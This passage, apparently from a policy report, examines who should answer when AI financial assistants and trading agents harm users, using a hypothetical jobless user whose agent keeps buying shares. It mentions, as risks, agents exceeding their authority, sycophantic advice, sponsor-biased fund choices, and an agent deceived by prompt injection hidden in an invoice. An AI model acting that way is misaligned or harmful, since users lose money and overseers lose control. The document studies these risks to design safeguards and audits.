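Suppose that two years ago, while Dana had a salary, her assistant recommended investing $1,000 a month in a share fund, and she gave it standing permission to make the purchases. She has now lost her job. Unless someone intervenes, the assistant will move $12,000 of her $15,000 in cash into shares over the next twelve months. She will then have to sell $37,000 of shares, instead of $25,000, to raise the $40,000 she needs. If prices fell by 30% after the last purchase, the newly bought shares alone would lose $3,600.

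A duty that applies each time the assistant makes a recommendation may not help Dana. The original advice was probably suitable when she received it, and each monthly purchase only carries it out. The rule against excessive trading wouldn't stop twelve small purchases either. A firm could comply with its duty all year while the plan used up the cash she needs.

Investment advisers owe a duty to monitor in a continuing relationship. A similar duty would require the assistant to notice that the user's salary had stopped, pause the next purchase, and ask her what had changed and when she needs the money.

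The duty that fits best depends partly on how much the agent decides. If Dana chose the fund, the amount and the date, the agent resembles a standing order at a bank, but if the agent chooses what to buy each month, it resembles a portfolio manager. The SEC said in 2019 that a broker with unlimited discretion over a customer's account acts as an investment adviser, and MiFID II's suitability rules cover firms that manage portfolios at their own discretion.

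Public puts its service in the first group. Its *Agents the basics* states that agents don't recommend trades and carry out only plans the customer creates. The agreement makes the customer "solely responsible for determining the on-going suitability" of an agent as their objectives and risk tolerance change. That leaves Dana with the whole duty to monitor.

Robinhood's position is harder to defend for some uses. According to Roberts, Robinhood holds that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that a customer who follows an agent's suggestion is much like one who asks the internet or a friend. But in one of Robinhood's sample requests, the customer tells an agent to read industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies. A friend who did that and then placed the orders would be making most of the investment decisions.

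Robinhood's brokerage is also a registered firm, so it can't argue that it falls outside financial regulation, as an AI company might. FINRA's *Types of AI Agents* (2026) confirms that FINRA's rules still apply to member firms that use AI, but that doesn't settle whether an agent's choice counts as the broker's recommendation, particularly if the customer brought the agent from elsewhere.

### What monitoring would take

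ChatGPT Finances could detect that Dana's pay had stopped, but it can't cancel an order at Public. Public's agent could stop buying, but Public says the agent doesn't account for a customer's goals or circumstances, and its agreement forbids customers from entering personal or sensitive information. A duty to monitor would achieve little unless it applied to a company with both the information and the power to act, or required the two companies to cooperate.

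A missing salary payment could also mean that Dana changed banks or took unpaid leave, or that the account link failed. When the cause is unclear, the sensible rule for investments is to pause. Delaying a $1,000 purchase by a month forgoes about $4 if the fund earns 5% a year, while a 30% fall would cost $300. But if the assistant also pays Dana's health insurance, an unnecessary pause could leave her without cover, so it should normally keep paying bills while it asks her.

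Firms can fairly object that monitoring is expensive and requires constant access to a customer's bank account. It might also give customers false confidence, because software can't detect a serious illness or a loan from a relative until it affects an account. A narrower duty to watch for particular events, which the customer and firm could list in the permission, would answer part of this objection.

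### Limits that Dana could set

A permission can limit the amount, the product, the period and the kinds of action the agent may take without asking, and it can specify the events that end it.

| Limit | What the brokers offer | What Dana could have set |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Robinhood restricts an agent to the money in its own account | $1,000 a month, and never if cash would fall below $15,000 |
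| Product | Public's customers choose among shares, options and crypto when they write the plan | One diversified fund |
| Period | Public's agents run until someone stops them | Twelve months, then ask again |
| Ending events | Public's agents can respond to prices, market events and changes in a portfolio | No salary for 35 days, or a large new bill |
| Reversibility | Public can't cancel or reverse a completed transaction | Ask before any sale that creates a tax bill |

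The minimum cash balance would be the most dependable of these limits for Dana. She has $15,000, so a high enough minimum would block the first purchase after she lost her job, even if the software mistook her severance pay for salary. But she would have to set it in advance. If she had chosen $10,000 while she felt secure, five more purchases would go through.

A separate account limits how much an agent can lose, but that limit may not match what the customer can afford to lose. The $12,000 that Dana's agent would invest is a small part of her total savings but most of her cash. A limit also doesn't help with a change she didn't foresee, which is the main argument for monitoring in addition to a limit.

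Mills expects firms to allow more automation for routine actions that are easy to reverse, and to apply stronger controls to high-value or consequential ones. Buying a fund is not fully reversible. Dana can sell it the next day, but she would get that day's price and might owe tax on any profit. A payment to a stranger can be far harder to undo.

### Approval by habit

Asking Dana to approve every action is the safest arrangement for some errors. She would probably notice an order for $10,000 instead of $1,000, or a purchase of the wrong fund. She is less likely to notice that a correct-looking order no longer suits her, because the approval screen doesn't show that she has lost her salary.

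People who get frequent requests also learn to approve them. Suppose an agent sends Dana 20 requests a month and one in 100 is wrong. Over two years she would see 480 requests, about five of them wrong, and would typically have approved dozens of good ones before each mistake. In a 2006 review of hospital prescribing systems, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. The figures show how easily people learn to dismiss warnings that are usually unhelpful, but they don't measure carelessness, because many of the alerts were irrelevant. Mills makes a similar point about staff in financial firms, whose oversight can weaken when they are overloaded, lack the right information or rely too readily on a model.

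Fewer, more informative requests would probably protect Dana more. An agent could make routine purchases without asking while her circumstances stayed the same, but ask first once her pay stopped. Its request could state the consequence: "This purchase would leave you $14,000 in cash, and you need $40,000 within a year." She would still have to read it, but it would contain the fact that makes the purchase unsuitable.

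Approval can also protect the company more than the customer. Once Dana has approved a trade, she will find it harder to argue that she didn't authorise it. Robinhood tells card customers that approving each purchase gives them "complete control", and that turning approvals off is their own decision. It holds them responsible for what the agent buys whether approvals are on or off.

### Who bears the loss from a mistaken payment

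Payment law mainly concerns whether the customer authorised a payment, and only secondarily whether it was sensible. In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. In the UK, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 serve a similar purpose, and since October 2024 banks have also had to reimburse most victims of scams involving domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000 a claim.

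| What went wrong | US bank payment | UK bank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses Dana's stolen login | Mostly the bank. Dana pays up to $50 if she reports the theft within two business days of learning of it, up to $500 if later, and possibly more if she doesn't report the payments within 60 days of her statement | Mostly the bank. Dana pays up to £35, or more if she was grossly negligent |
| The agent pays more than Dana allowed | Probably Dana, if the law treats the agent as someone she gave access to | Open to dispute, because she didn't consent to the larger payment |
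| The agent misreads her instruction and pays the wrong company | Probably Dana | Probably Dana, though the bank must try to recover money sent to a wrong account number |
| A fake invoice deceives the agent | Unclear | Unclear |

The second American answer comes from the official commentary on Regulation E. If a customer gives someone access to an account and that person exceeds their authority, the customer bears the loss until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The drafters had relatives and co-workers in mind. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so software doesn't obviously qualify. A bank could argue that Dana gave access to the company behind the agent, or that the agent is her tool. Electronic transactions law in most states supports the second argument, since it lets software form a binding contract for its user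 even if no human reviewed the contract.

The hardest case is an agent that has been deceived, for example by an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page or an invoice (prompt injection). If a criminal tricks Dana into revealing her login and then makes a payment, American regulators treat the payment as unauthorised. If the criminal tricks her into sending the money herself, Regulation E generally doesn't protect her. A deceived agent falls between the two, because Dana never saw the invoice but did give the agent the power to pay it. The British reimbursement rules have a similar gap because they assume that the criminal deceived the customer.

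Robinhood's card comes under separate American rules for credit cards, which limit a customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But a purchase by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised, and Robinhood states in its terms that the customer authorises the agent. Robinhood says its staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did and help resolve disputes, but it doesn't promise a refund. American Banker's *Robinhood's bet on agentic trading and purchasing is 'wake-up call'* asked Visa and the card's issuing bank how they would handle a disputed charge when an agent had misunderstood the customer, but neither replied.

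None of this is likely to help Dana with the monthly share purchases, because Regulation E generally excludes transfers whose main purpose is to buy or sell securities through a registered broker. She would have to bring a claim against the broker or the agent's maker instead. Under Robinhood's terms, the customer assumes all risk for an agent's orders. As far as the law allows, Public's terms disclaim most liability and limit the rest to what the customer paid for the service in the previous twelve months. She could still take a broker to FINRA arbitration and argue that the firm recommended the plan or had agreed to monitor it.

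## Which duties have been proposed and how they could be checked

Under Public's terms, only Dana is responsible for judging whether an agent still suits her. Most reform proposals would make a company responsible for part of that judgment. They differ on which company, how much of the judgment it would take on, and whether its duty would cover her debts and budget as well as her shares.

### A full fiduciary duty

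Under the most demanding proposal, any company whose assistant knows a user's finances would be that user's fiduciary, with duties of care and loyalty for as long as the relationship lasts. Most of the scholarship behind this proposal concerns AI agents in general. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, and treats loyalty as one of the central problems. Kolt doubts that the usual incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on software that acts very fast and makes decisions that are hard to interpret. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that replacing a human agent with an AI one shouldn't lower a company's duty of care. Because software has no intentions, they would judge the company by objective standards of conduct.

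A duty attached to the relationship could cover Dana's credit card as well as her shares. It could also cover failures to speak up, so an assistant's maker might be in breach if the assistant detected that her salary had stopped but said nothing while an old savings plan continued.

Opponents can object that these duties attach a human adviser's liabilities to a cheap subscription. Companies might respond by dropping account links or refusing personal questions, which would most hurt users who can't afford an adviser. Supporters can point to American annuities, where fiduciary duties improved clients' returns. But annuity sellers had commissions to give up, while much of the bad advice from assistants comes from sycophancy and outdated notes. A duty of loyalty does little about either problem, so the benefit would depend on the duty of care, which costs much more to meet. A duty of loyalty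 alone would still address referral fees and sponsored answers.

### Suitability duties that depend on what the assistant does

A second group would impose suitability duties on any system that gives personal recommendations, whatever its maker calls it. The CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, takes this position in its *Response to the FCA's Review into the long-term impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), which it sent to the Mills Review. It warns of "advice by architecture", in which an interface steers people towards products or helps build their portfolios without making what the law counts as a recommendation. It would make governance stricter as a system moves from assisting to advising to acting alone. An explanation of diversification would fall in the lowest tier, a recommended share of stocks in the middle, and Dana's automatic monthly purchases in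 the highest.

Mills calls the middle case "advice-like support", meaning highly personalised help that would count as regulated advice if it fell inside the regulatory perimeter. The review notes that the same boundary problem arises in debt, savings, pensions and mortgages. It also points to Britain's Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury can regulate a specific activity without requiring full authorisation. An AI company could then owe a suitability duty without having to become an investment firm. Mills wants the FCA to prepare such tools in case evidence of harm emerges, not to use them immediately.

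The CFA Institute also wants every firm to have a single point of regulatory responsibility for what happens to the customer. If Plaid's software mistook Dana's severance pay for salary and ChatGPT then advised her badly, each company could blame the other. If the principle applied across companies, Dana could complain to OpenAI, which could try to recover the cost from Plaid.

Some supporters have a commercial interest. Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, a trade body for British wealth managers and advisers, called for a "level playing field for regulated firms", according to International Adviser. PIMFA's members would benefit if AI companies had to bear similar costs. If the FCA is overlooking regulated advice, as Fatchett argues it may be, enforcing existing law would impose some of those costs.

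Deciding when the duty starts is difficult in practice. Within a minute, Dana might ask what diversification means, mention her balance, and ask what to sell. Companies could also avoid the duty with vague answers such as "many people in your position consider selling". Legislators could reduce that problem by applying the duty whenever the software used a person's accounts, or what it remembers about them, to answer a question about what they should do with their money, however the answer was worded. That would exclude a request for last month's grocery total. Borderline cases would remain, as they do under FINRA's rules for human brokers.

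### A lighter guidance regime

A lighter duty could follow Britain's targeted support, which offers suggestions designed for groups of similar customers. Marianna Hunt of the fund manager Fidelity International told International Adviser that targeted support would allow clearer nudges at key moments. CFA UK (2026), the CFA Institute's British society, welcomed a wider FCA plan to simplify advice rules but said that client understanding must not suffer. Neither Hunt nor CFA UK was proposing a regime for chatbots.

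An assistant may know much more about a customer than targeted support requires, so a rule that let it base suggestions on what suits a broad group could excuse it for ignoring the $40,000 in Dana's file. Supporters could answer that the assistant would have to exclude anyone whose stored facts made the suggestion plainly wrong, and that a rough suggestion is better than nothing for people without an adviser. That is a good answer for simple steps such as building emergency savings, but it is less convincing for deciding which shares Dana should sell. Targeted support also doesn't cover debt advice.

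### Consumer protection and liability only

Governments could instead impose no specific duty on AI companies and rely on the general law against deception, carelessness and defective products. Britain's current approach is close to this. The FCA has asked AI companies for disclaimers and, Albu reports, also expects "operational safeguards" to support them. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over several kinds of harm, including financial injury.

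General law can cover budgeting and debt, and it gives companies little reason to withdraw useful features. But it mostly applies after someone has lost money, and a claim as small as Dana's may not be worth bringing. A regulator can bring one case on behalf of many users, but it would still need evidence, which an unlicensed company may have had no duty to keep.

This approach also works best if users know they have less protection. In July the FCA surveyed 666 British adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. EconoTimes reports that 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed AI-generated financial information was regulated.

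### A public-interest service

Mills recommends that the FCA consider bringing organisations together to develop a free AI service for financial information, guidance and support. The Money and Pensions Service, a public body that already provides free guidance, could run it. The partners could build a new system, join existing services in one interface or commission an outside company. The service might cover debt, pensions, savings, fraud and how to complain.

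The review's reasoning is that without a public service, the best AI may be available only to people who pay, or may come with commercial interests. But a public service wouldn't improve the answers people get from ChatGPT, and the people who need it most might not use it, as happened when the German brokerage offered unbiased advice. It could still provide a second opinion, which helped people discount biased advice in the experiments by Cain and colleagues. Mills leaves open who would pay for the service and who would be responsible for its mistakes.

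| Proposal | Covers debt and budgeting? | Who would answer to Dana | Effect on access | Could a probabilistic system comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary duty | Yes, if it attaches to the relationship | The assistant's maker | Largest risk of withdrawal | Loyalty is easier to meet than continuous care |
| Suitability by function | Only if lawmakers extend it beyond investments | The company that makes the recommendation | Some companies may avoid personal answers | Probably, with fixed checks on serious errors |
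| Lighter guidance | Not under targeted support | The authorised firm | Small cost | Most easily, because fixed rules can define the groups |
| General law only | Yes | Whichever company she can show was at fault | Smallest cost | Courts would judge it mainly after a loss |
| Public service | Yes | Undecided | Adds a free source | More easily if its scope is narrow |

### Whether a probabilistic system can comply

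A language model can give different answers to the same question. This alone does not rule out compliance, because suitability rules require a reasonable basis for a recommendation, not a perfect outcome, and human advisers are inconsistent too. But giving good answers on average would not excuse a seriously unsuitable one.

Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, a company that sells suitability software to wealth managers, told International Adviser that firms will need "auditable suitability logic". A firm could provide this by having the model hold the conversation while ordinary software applies a few fixed rules. For example, the software could subtract a client's cash from what they need within a year, then reject any plan that left the difference ($25,000 in Dana's case) in shares. The rule gives the same result every time if the facts are right.

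Companies would have to test the rest of the advice statistically. If an assistant gives no unsuitable answers in n independent tests, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible failure rate, with 95% confidence, at about

3 / n

Even if 300 tests produce no unsuitable answers, the true rate of unsuitable answers could still be 1%. OpenAI says 200 million people ask ChatGPT about money every month. If each asked one question of the tested kind, a 1% rate would mean two million unsuitable answers a month. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, but a real client who forgets to mention a bill is harder to advise than an invented one who states every fact clearly. The CFA Institute wants firms to test how customers actually use a system, not only how the firm intends them to use it.

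### Five checks

Regulators or outside researchers could test much of what these duties require by changing one thing at a time.

| Check | Method | What a pass would show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same client twice | Repeat identical facts, then change only the answer about risk | The advice is stable | That it is suitable |
| Vary one fact | Move Dana's $40,000 bill from next year to 2036 | The assistant uses her time horizon | That it uses her other facts properly |
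| Turn memory on and off | Ask the same question with and without each stored note | Her mistaken belief doesn't change the recommendation | That her other notes are current |
| Swap the sponsor | Keep two funds the same and change which one pays | Payment doesn't decide between them | That the assistant hasn't left out a better fund |
| Record the memories used | Save the notes, account data, instructions and model version behind each answer | An investigator can see what the model received | Which note caused the answer |

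Bakshi and colleagues have already built the first check. They released their code and all 77,014 model replies so that a company or regulator could run the same audit. They repeated part of the test at "temperature 0", a setting meant to remove most of the randomness from a model's answers. When the client's answer changed, the advice moved about as much as it had at the original setting, so a company can't fix this problem with temperature 0.

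A model could pass by recommending 60% stocks to everyone, so Bakshi and colleagues divide the average movement in advice for the same client by the spread of advice across different clients. Suppose one model's advice moves by 10 points and has a spread of 25, which gives a ratio of 0.4. A second model's advice moves by 5 points and has a spread of 5, which gives a ratio of 1. The second model is less stable relative to how much it tailors its advice, even though its advice moves less.

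The second and third checks need pairs of cases, one where the advice should change and one where it should not. Changing the date of the bill should alter the advice, but changing Dana's gender should not. Removing the note about the $40,000 should affect the choice of what to sell, but removing her belief about her former employer's shares should not. An assistant that ignored all its memories would pass only half of the memory test.

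Testers usually need the company's cooperation to swap the sponsor, because outsiders can't see its contracts or hidden instructions. If the bias came from training, changing the sponsor in the prompt might have no effect. Testers could then swap the two funds' names while leaving each fund's fees and holdings unchanged. An assistant would fail this test if it chose a fund by its name instead of its costs.

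The record of memories has to come from the software, because a model's output often omits a profile that influenced it. After a complaint, an investigator could delete one note and ask the question another 50 times. If the average recommendation fell from 90% in shares to 60%, the note probably mattered. But the investigator would need the same model version, and the company may have retired it by then.

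Mills recommends that the FCA work with developers and researchers to build its own ability to assess AI models, but says this should not become a certification scheme. Under that plan, a company could not advertise a good assessment result as FCA approval.

### What OpenAI's benchmark measures

OpenAI has published ChatGPT's scores on its own benchmark of difficult personal finance tasks, and it worked with more than 50 finance professionals to build the benchmark and grade the answers. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Thinking, then the default model for Finances, scored 79 out of 100. GPT-5.5 Pro, available only on the more expensive Pro plan, scored 82.5. OpenAI says both did better than earlier models.

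The score is a weighted combination of accuracy and quality as the experts judged it, but OpenAI didn't give the weights in its announcement. If they were equal, 79 could mean 95 for quality and 63 for accuracy, or the reverse. The average also doesn't show how serious the failures were. A model could score 79 by giving a fairly good answer every time or, which would be much more dangerous for Dana, by giving perfect answers to 79% of the questions and worthless ones to the rest.

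OpenAI says a helpful answer should account for income, spending, balances, debts, goals and timing, and make clear when the assistant needs more information. This list is broader than securities law because it includes debt and budgeting, but it omits attitude to risk and capacity for loss, which are central to suitability. OpenAI reports no benchmark results for human advisers, and no test of outdated memories, repeated questions or commercial conflicts. The benchmark is therefore reasonable evidence that the newer models answer hard money questions better than older ones, but weak evidence that they would meet an adviser's duties.

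SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 60% on FinanceAgent, an outside benchmark of tasks such as analysing company earnings reports. This is lower than OpenAI's score but doesn't contradict it, because a model could be poor at reading company accounts and still plan a household budget well. The academic tests of repeated answers, misleading profiles and sponsored products are closer to the five checks, but none covers all five. Combining these methods for one invented client, over several simulated years of conversations, would test an assistant with memory more directly than any of the tests so far.

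### What licensed firms must already do

Brokers and advisers that use AI already have duties to supervise it, keep records and handle complaints, but an AI company outside the regulatory perimeter generally doesn't.

| | American broker | Authorised British firm |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Written procedures and responsible supervisors, including for outside AI tools | Senior managers remain accountable, and the firm must monitor customer outcomes |
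| Records | Business communications for at least three years | Suitability records generally for at least five years |
| Complaints | Keeps written complaints for at least four years; customers can use FINRA arbitration | Normally replies within eight weeks; eligible customers can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service |

In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA added a section on generative AI. The section describes saving prompts and outputs, recording which model version a firm used, and having people review the results. FINRA also warns that AI agents may exceed their authority and that their multi-step decisions can be hard to trace. The report creates no new legal requirements. A broker's existing duty to keep communications would probably cover an answer sent to Dana, but it is less clear whether that duty covers the list of memories used to produce the answer.

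SEC rules also generally require American brokers whose recommendations need a suitability assessment to send customers their recorded finances and investment objectives for correction at least every 36 months. A check that infrequent might still have missed Dana's two-year-old note. An assistant could ask her to check its notes far more often at almost no cost, particularly after her salary stopped.

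Albu reports that Britain's FCA expects regulated firms to understand how much autonomy their AI systems have and to control the risks in real time. Firms must also prepare for customers who use an AI agent to deal with them, by working out what the customer has authorised and how to help if something goes wrong. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported on 30 November that the regulator had outlined good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits. EconoTimes reports that an earlier set of examples, from October, added no new requirements. The FCA also wants major incident reports to include significant AI failures and near misses.

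Making someone accountable for an AI system doesn't ensure that they understand it. The CFA Institute cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 84% of firms had a person accountable for their approach to AI, but 46% reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used, often because another company had supplied it. Firms told the Mills Review that they could see little of how the models they buy work and had little control over them. A licensed firm can be responsible for an answer it can't explain, unless its contract gives it access to the supplier's records and tests.

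Keeping better records also reduces privacy. OpenAI's policy is to delete synced data from disconnected accounts, which protects Dana if she no longer wants the company to have it. But if she complained two years later that ChatGPT had misread her finances, the data needed to check her claim could be gone. A record-keeping rule could require the company to store only the facts and notes behind each recommendation, keep them separate from advertising and training systems, and give Dana a copy.
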